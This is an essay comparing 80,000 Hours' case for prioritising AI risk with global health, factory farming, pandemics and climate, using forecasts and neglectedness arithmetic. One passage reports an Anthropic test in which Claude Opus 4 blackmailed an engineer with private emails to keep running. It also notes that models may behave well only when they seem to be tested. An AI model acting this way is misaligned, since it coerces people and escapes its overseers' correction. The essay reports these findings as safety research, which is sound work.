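Time horizons are less informative about when AI will take over whole jobs. Wiblin pointed out in July that METR used mostly clean software tasks and compared the models with people who were new to the code. Someone who knew the code well might in some cases need only a tenth of the time. At a 50% success rate, by METR's rule of thumb, models always complete about a third of the tasks, sometimes complete another third and never complete the rest, so a company could not dismiss its programmers on that basis. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any particular time horizon would show that a company could do without its programmers.

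Forecasters have nevertheless brought their dates forward. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several who did so in November in response to a new METR report. One was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Wiblin had quoted in February on how much less useful AI was than it looked. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) now expected superintelligence by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed his own predictions and found that he and most forecasters had expected progress to be too slow, while the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Progress has still been slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put it at about 65% of the scenario’s pace, then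 raised that to about 75% in July.

### The organisation's five-step argument

Also in February 2026, Wiblin's fellow host Zershaaneh Qureshi set out the organisation's case in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*. It has five steps:

1. AI could replace human labour in some of the most economically valuable fields, including scientific research.
2. Replacing that labour could transform society as farming and industry did, because growth has always depended on how fast people can come up with ideas and carry them out.
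3. The change could be extremely fast. Companies could run anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI worker, and AI that improved AI could speed things up further. Some researchers think a century of progress could fit into a decade.
4. Rapid change would bring several grave risks at once. People could lose control of AI agents, small groups could use AI to seize power, and biological weapons could become easier to make. Societies might also have to decide how to treat digital beings, and the strain could lead to war.
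5. People can make progress on these risks, and few are trying.

Wiblin's 2023 argument covers little of this beyond the loss of control in step four. Qureshi's version is broader, and part of it holds even if Wiblin is wrong about agents. A dictator could use an obedient AI, and a terrorist could get help with a virus from one with no goals. Qureshi also said that these dangers could arise before the whole economy changes.

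The third step goes furthest beyond what Wiblin had argued, and his July essay contains some of the best reasons to doubt it. Even if AI did all the work of AI researchers, it would still need scarce chips to run experiments. One researcher told him that some tasks which took a year of doctoral work a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Such large improvements in tools had only kept progress in the field roughly constant, because the remaining problems were harder. Qureshi accepted that bottlenecks like these could slow the change or stop it early.

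She answered that people should prepare for a rapid transformation even if the chance of it is only about 10%. This is a convincing case for doing something, but it does not establish what the next person should work on. Wiblin's 2017 comparison to fire insurance had the same problem. If rapid change has a 10% chance of happening, and would lead to an existential catastrophe one time in ten, the resulting risk is 1%, the bottom of Wiblin's 2017 range. That is still a very large risk, but whether it outranks other problems depends on how many people already work on it and how much they can achieve. Qureshi acknowledged that doubt about the speed of change makes AI harder to compare with problems such as factory farming.

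Qureshi argued that the field is neglected, citing a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. 80,000 Hours considers that count too low because it covered only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks. By comparison, Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

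The field is small, but much bigger than the group of under 100 people Wiblin described in 2017. On the old scoring rubric, 100 full-time staff earned 8 points for neglectedness, while 1,100 people would earn about 5.9 and 3,000 about 5. Adding one person now increases total effort by a proportion 11 to 30 times smaller than in 2017. For that person to do as much good as before, the risk would have to be larger or the work more effective. Researchers now have real systems to study, which should help, but Qureshi did not estimate how much of the risk extra people could remove.

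### What Wiblin asks of people now

On 25 November 2026, Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that it would be fantastic if readers could switch to working on AI risk full time. He linked to 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, which lists paths including technical research, policy, security, advocacy and grantmaking. But he recognised that most people cannot change jobs, and wrote the rest of the piece for them.

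Wiblin asked his audience to put pressure on governments. He argued that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not treat it as a top concern. If they did, politicians would be afraid of taking the blame for a disaster. Wiblin thought the US government could stop a race to superintelligence fairly easily if that were its top priority. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in buildings at known locations.

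Wiblin offered seven projects and told readers to pick one and start that week. They included talking candidly to friends and colleagues, writing to and visiting elected representatives, and posting on social media, where he said bot farms were creating a false impression of support for the AI race. He conceded that each person would have only a modest effect, but thought the public as a whole could probably influence the outcome more than the AI companies could. The second claim is about millions of people acting together, so it is little evidence of how much good one person's letter does. These projects also take far less time than a career, so a letter can be worth an hour of work even if its effect would not justify a year.

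The appeal follows his 2023 advice that people who expect the public to stop dangerous AI should help make that happen. Asking people to write to politicians is also riskier than it sounds. In 2017 Wiblin had warned that careless policy work could start an arms race. Now he wanted the United States to seek a treaty with China by presenting evidence of the danger and offering trade concessions. If those failed, he listed threatening to race and win, with sabotage of Chinese AI projects as a last resort. A public campaign that made AI a top national priority could lead to the treaty, but its organisers would not control which of these options a government chose.

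## The case for putting other problems first

Wiblin has often discussed rival causes on his podcast. In 2017 he interviewed Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, and in 2021 he interviewed Alexander Berger, who led its work on global health. Each time he told listeners that Open Philanthropy was a major donor to 80,000 Hours. Neither guest argued that AI should not be the top priority. Most people who doubt the danger from AI, or the arithmetic that makes it outweigh every other problem, are debating those questions in general rather than responding to Wiblin.

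### Global health

People who work on global health know roughly what it costs to save a life. GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities, has found some that can save a child's life for about $3,000. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd compares this with the $1 million or more that Britain's National Health Service and many US agencies will spend to save one life. On those figures, he argues, a year at an organisation such as the Malaria Consortium might improve health as much as 300 years in a typical healthcare job in a rich country would.

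The field also has a record of success. Annual deaths from diarrhoea have fallen by 3 million over five decades, partly because of a cheap rehydration treatment. Wars and political famines killed about 2 million people a year in the 20th century, so Todd reckons this work saved more lives than world peace would have. Some parts of the field are also uncrowded. In *Village gossip, pesticide bans, and gene drives*, a compilation 80,000 Hours released in April 2026, Lucia Coulter discusses the neglected benefits of reducing lead exposure and how her organisation quickly expanded to 17 countries.

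Berger told Wiblin that the main attraction was being able to save many lives, learn along the way and look back at a world that had gone differently as a result. Trials can show that a new kind of bed net works 20% better than the old one, so that a charity can switch, but nobody can run such a trial on human extinction. Berger said "we never observed the base rate of existential risk". He accepted that most of what matters morally may lie in the far future, but he doubted that anyone could predict or steer it well. He was also wary of relying entirely on one long chain of reasoning, even if each step looked strong.

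Wiblin asked Berger why research and lobbying, if they could multiply the value of a grant tenfold in America, did not easily beat bed nets when aimed at the world's poorest people. Berger said his team had searched for years and found options about as good as bed nets, but nothing ten times better that could absorb a lot of money. Wiblin also pointed out that safety researchers who work on existing AI models get fast feedback. Berger called that work awesome, but he was less willing to bet on a problem that people had to solve on the first try.

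Berger also asked Wiblin how much of the expected value of Wiblin's career depended on AI. "I suppose a large fraction of it," Wiblin said, though most of his episodes at the time were about other topics.

Berger conceded that longtermism had a better claim on people's careers than on their donations, because global health already had billions of dollars and a large workforce, while longtermist projects relied on a small movement for their staff. But he warned that careers are long, and that someone who specialises now may find in 20 years that longtermists have moved on to something else.

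### Factory farming

Bollard told Wiblin (2017), in podcast episode *#8*, that farms held about 23 billion chickens, 6 billion mammals and between 35 billion and 140 billion fish at any moment. Worldwide spending on advocacy for farmed animals had been about $20 million a year and had recently reached perhaps $50 million. Todd now puts it at about $400 million, which is under 1% of what Americans donate to international development.

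Much of the money has gone into persuading companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Bollard estimated in 2017 that each dollar moved at least 150 hens out of cages for a year, assuming the campaigns had brought the change forward by only five years. Todd more recently put the spending at $85 million over ten years and the number of birds already spared at about a billion, or roughly 12 birds per dollar. That is close to the figure in a chapter title from Bollard's later interview with Patel, "$1 can prevent 10 years of animal suffering". The 2017 estimate relied on pledges that companies had yet to carry out, so the lower figure is safer to use.

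Wiblin asked whether counting animals was misleading, since a chicken's brain is about a hundredth the size of a pig's. Bollard agreed that chickens did not obviously suffer more in total than pigs, but he doubted that brain size was a good guide, because by that standard people should worry most about sperm whales. When Wiblin wanted a way to compare animal suffering with human suffering, Bollard said that for now researchers could only make comparisons within a species, for example by seeing how hard a hen will work to leave a cage or reach a nesting box.

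Wiblin also asked how good life was outside the cage. A caged American hen had about 67 square inches of space, roughly the area of an iPad. Industry standards for cage-free barns required at least 144, along with perches, nesting boxes and somewhere to dust-bathe. But the barns were crowded, most had no outdoor access, and death rates varied a lot with how well the barns were managed. Bollard considered the change a significant improvement but did not claim it made the hens' lives good.

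The results have been fairly easy to check. When Bollard returned to the podcast in 2021, 28% of American laying hens were cage-free, up from 6% in 2015, although some large retailers were far behind on their promises. He has since put the figure at 47% in the United States and 62% in the European Union.

The remaining disagreement is mostly moral. At 12 birds per dollar, the $3,000 that saves a child would keep about 35,000 hens out of cages, and no experiment can settle which a donor should choose. Bollard's best argument starts from the common belief that abusing a pet is wrong. In a 2024 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, published by 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that treating a pet pig the way factory farms treat their pigs would be a felony in the United States.

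### Pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

The case for worrying about other global catastrophes doesn't depend on forecasts about AGI. COVID-19 most likely killed more than 20 million people and caused over $10 trillion in damage. Biotechnology keeps getting cheaper, and Todd thinks an engineered pandemic could kill over 90% of the population. He estimates that total spending on preventing the worst pandemics is under $10 billion a year.

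Biosecurity work is also unusually concrete. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in waste water and look for anything growing exponentially. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, and building owners can install ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air. Engineers and managers can do much of this without training in biology.

Nuclear weapons already exist. Todd thinks a large nuclear war is about as likely over the next century as a pandemic that kills 100 million people. He ranks conflict between great powers lower than AI partly because of what he thinks would happen afterwards. He asks readers to compare a war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse for someone who counts only people alive today, but vastly worse for someone who also counts future generations, because nobody is left to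 have descendants. A reader who doesn't count future generations should therefore rank nuclear war higher than Todd does.

The case for putting climate change first is that it is already doing damage and will hurt the poorest people most. Todd accepts this but does not expect climate change to end civilisation. Warming of 2–3°C is most likely, and even at 6°C most of the planet would remain habitable. If warming cut world output by 30%, he calculates, 75 years of ordinary growth would still leave people about four times richer than today. That calculation assumes growth continues through the disruption, which climate pessimists doubt. His argument that climate change is less neglected is harder to answer, since the world already spends about $1.6 trillion a year on it.

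### Todd's reply

Todd's reply to all these rivals starts from the claim that future people matter. Leaving broken glass in a forest is wrong if a child will step on it tomorrow, and most people think it is still wrong if the child steps on it in 100 years. Future people cannot vote or buy anything, so present institutions neglect them. There could also be a great many of them. At one generation per century, 100 million years would hold a million generations. Problems such as poverty may eventually be solved if civilisation survives, but extinction would permanently rule that out. Todd concludes that preventing existential catastrophes is probably the best way to help future people, and that AI is the largest of the neglected existential risks.

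80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts loss of control over AI first, AI-enabled concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third, and describes the three as nearly tied. It ranks great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change below them. So even on the organisation's own view, a person with a clear talent for pandemic prevention has little reason to leave it for AI.

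Todd estimates that work on the best global health programmes does about 100 times as much good as typical work on American social problems, and that work on AI risk could plausibly do 100 times more than that. His reasons for the second figure are that AI risks receive less than 1% as much investment as global health and that the stakes are existential. The first reason alone would be enough to produce a factor of 100, but only if extra effort achieved as much in AI safety as in malaria.

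Todd also expects that advanced AI, if it goes well, would make other problems easier to solve, for instance by producing cheap substitutes for meat. Bollard has answered this argument, though without addressing Todd or Wiblin. He says that technology has so far expanded factory farming, and that AI might help companies push animals' bodies even further. Somebody would also have to persuade people to eat the substitutes and politicians not to ban them.

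### How likely a catastrophe is

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, debated the risks of extinction. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. According to 80,000 Hours, the two groups agreed that powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so they differed mainly about what would happen once it existed. Even the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a catastrophe from AI within 1,000 years.

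Those forecasts predate ChatGPT and most of the AI agents now in use. Later estimates from people in the field are higher. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was at least a 5% chance of extinction or something comparably bad, and between a third and a half of them said 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance at 10–20% within 30 years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Todd wrote in the 2026 chapter that he thought 5% was too low.

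Yann LeCun has called the fear of extinction from AI preposterous, and Gary Marcus, Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell are also sceptical. They are arguing about AI in general, and even if they estimated the risk as low, that would not be enough to decide whether to work on malaria.

The tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction at 3% and its skilled forecasters put it at 0.38%, and nobody can score such forecasts in time to learn from them. This roughly eightfold gap has a limited effect on the ranking. It is worth just under two points on Wiblin's old scale, and 80,000 Hours had put AI 100 to 1,000 times above factory farming in scale. Someone who doubts the higher probability therefore still has to address how much future people matter.

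### What future people add

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the arithmetic that makes their number decisive. He disputes the general argument for reducing existential risk, which other philosophers developed, rather than Wiblin's ranking.

Suppose every century has the same value, *v*, and the same chance of extinction, *r*. The expected value of this century and all later ones is then:

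v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth. Suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk, *r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*, and survival is worth *v* ÷ *r*, where *v* is the value of one century, so the gain is *f* × *v*. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century, and removing all of it is worth one century. A higher risk does not raise the gain, because the larger increase in the chance of survival is offset by a shorter expected future.

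The expected future becomes vast again if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries are much safer. If the later risk were one in 10,000 per century, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 more centuries. Todd could reply that a chance of such safety is enough, since a 1% chance of a million generations gives an expected 10,000 generations. This is a fair answer, but it makes the case for AI rely on a small probability of an enormous benefit, and Berger did not want to stake everything on that kind of argument.

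Wiblin's conclusion may hold even if we count only people alive today. Todd notes that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is equivalent to saving about 80 million of them. At GiveWell's figure of $3,000 per life, saving that many people would cost $240 billion. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on AI alignment and control at about $1 billion. To match the best health charities, a year of that spending would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points. That is about 1/700 of the risk the AI experts estimated in 2022, or 1/90 of the risk the superforecasters estimated.

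Neither target looks absurd. But the comparison is slightly too favourable to AI, because a child saved from malaria has more years left than the average person, and some victims of a catastrophe in 2090 have not been born yet. It also leaves out animals. Neel Nanda, now a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was sceptical of longtermism but went into AI safety because he thought AGI was a real danger to people alive today.

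### Whether an extra worker lowers the risk

In his interview with Berger, Wiblin divided feedback into two stages, first whether a project achieves its immediate goal and then whether achieving it helps. Bed nets pass both, because trials link them to fewer deaths. AI safety research increasingly passes the first. In one Anthropic test, its model Claude Opus 4 used private emails to blackmail an engineer in 90% of cases so that it could keep running. Researchers can change how they train a model and see whether the blackmail rate falls.

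Nobody has shown how much a lower score on such a test reduces the risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours warns that a model may learn to behave well only in situations that look like tests. Todd says progress is much harder to judge on AI than on global health, pandemics or factory farming, and claims only that many projects seem likely to help at least a bit.

If a popular line of AI safety research turned out to be as useless as animal advocates' leaflets, its supporters might not find out in time. Some advocates used to believe that leaflets turned people vegetarian, based on studies that advocacy groups had run themselves, sometimes without a control group. In 2021, Bollard told Wiblin about a better study that followed people's purchases for two years and found no significant fall in meat consumption. Funders such as Open Philanthropy had already put their money into corporate campaigns.

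Some of the work may even have made things worse. Berger cited the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of early worry about AI was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up the technology's development. Berger did not say Nielsen was right, but he thought the movement had given the possibility too little attention. Wiblin gave a similar warning about careless policy work in 2017.

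### How much the field's growth weakens the case

The case for prioritizing AI risk has weakened most on neglectedness. In 2017 Wiblin put spending on the problem at $10 million a year. At $1 billion a year, spending would be 100 times as high, which would lower the score on his rubric from 8 to 4 and mean that an extra person adds a hundredth as much in proportional terms. The staffing counts imply a smaller but still large fall in neglectedness. Companies still spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year making AI more powerful, which may make the problem bigger but does not make safety work more neglected.

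Factory farming, at $400 million, now scores about 4.8, making it slightly more neglected than AI. Bollard counts a few thousand full-time advocates in the whole movement, about as many people as 80,000 Hours thinks work on the most important AI risks.

A rough calculation, which neither Wiblin nor Todd has made, combines these changes. 80,000 Hours once judged AI to be 100 to 1,000 times larger in scale, which gives it a lead of four to six points. Adjusting for today's spending cuts that lead by 0.8 points, to between 3.2 and 5.2. Replacing Wiblin's estimate of the risk with the superforecasters' 0.38% cuts it by about 1.8 more, to between 1.4 and 3.4. Wiblin called a difference of up to three points a close call. The calculation assumes that the two problems are equally solvable, as 80,000 Hours once judged them to be, but the evidence for solvability is now better for hens.

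Growth has also been uneven. According to 80,000 Hours, only tens of people work mainly on preventing someone from using AI to seize power, and a handful on how to treat digital minds. Todd thinks the right person could do even more good by pioneering one of these newer problems than by joining one of the top three. The 2017 argument from neglectedness still applies to these smaller fields, although far fewer people are suited to starting a field than to joining one.
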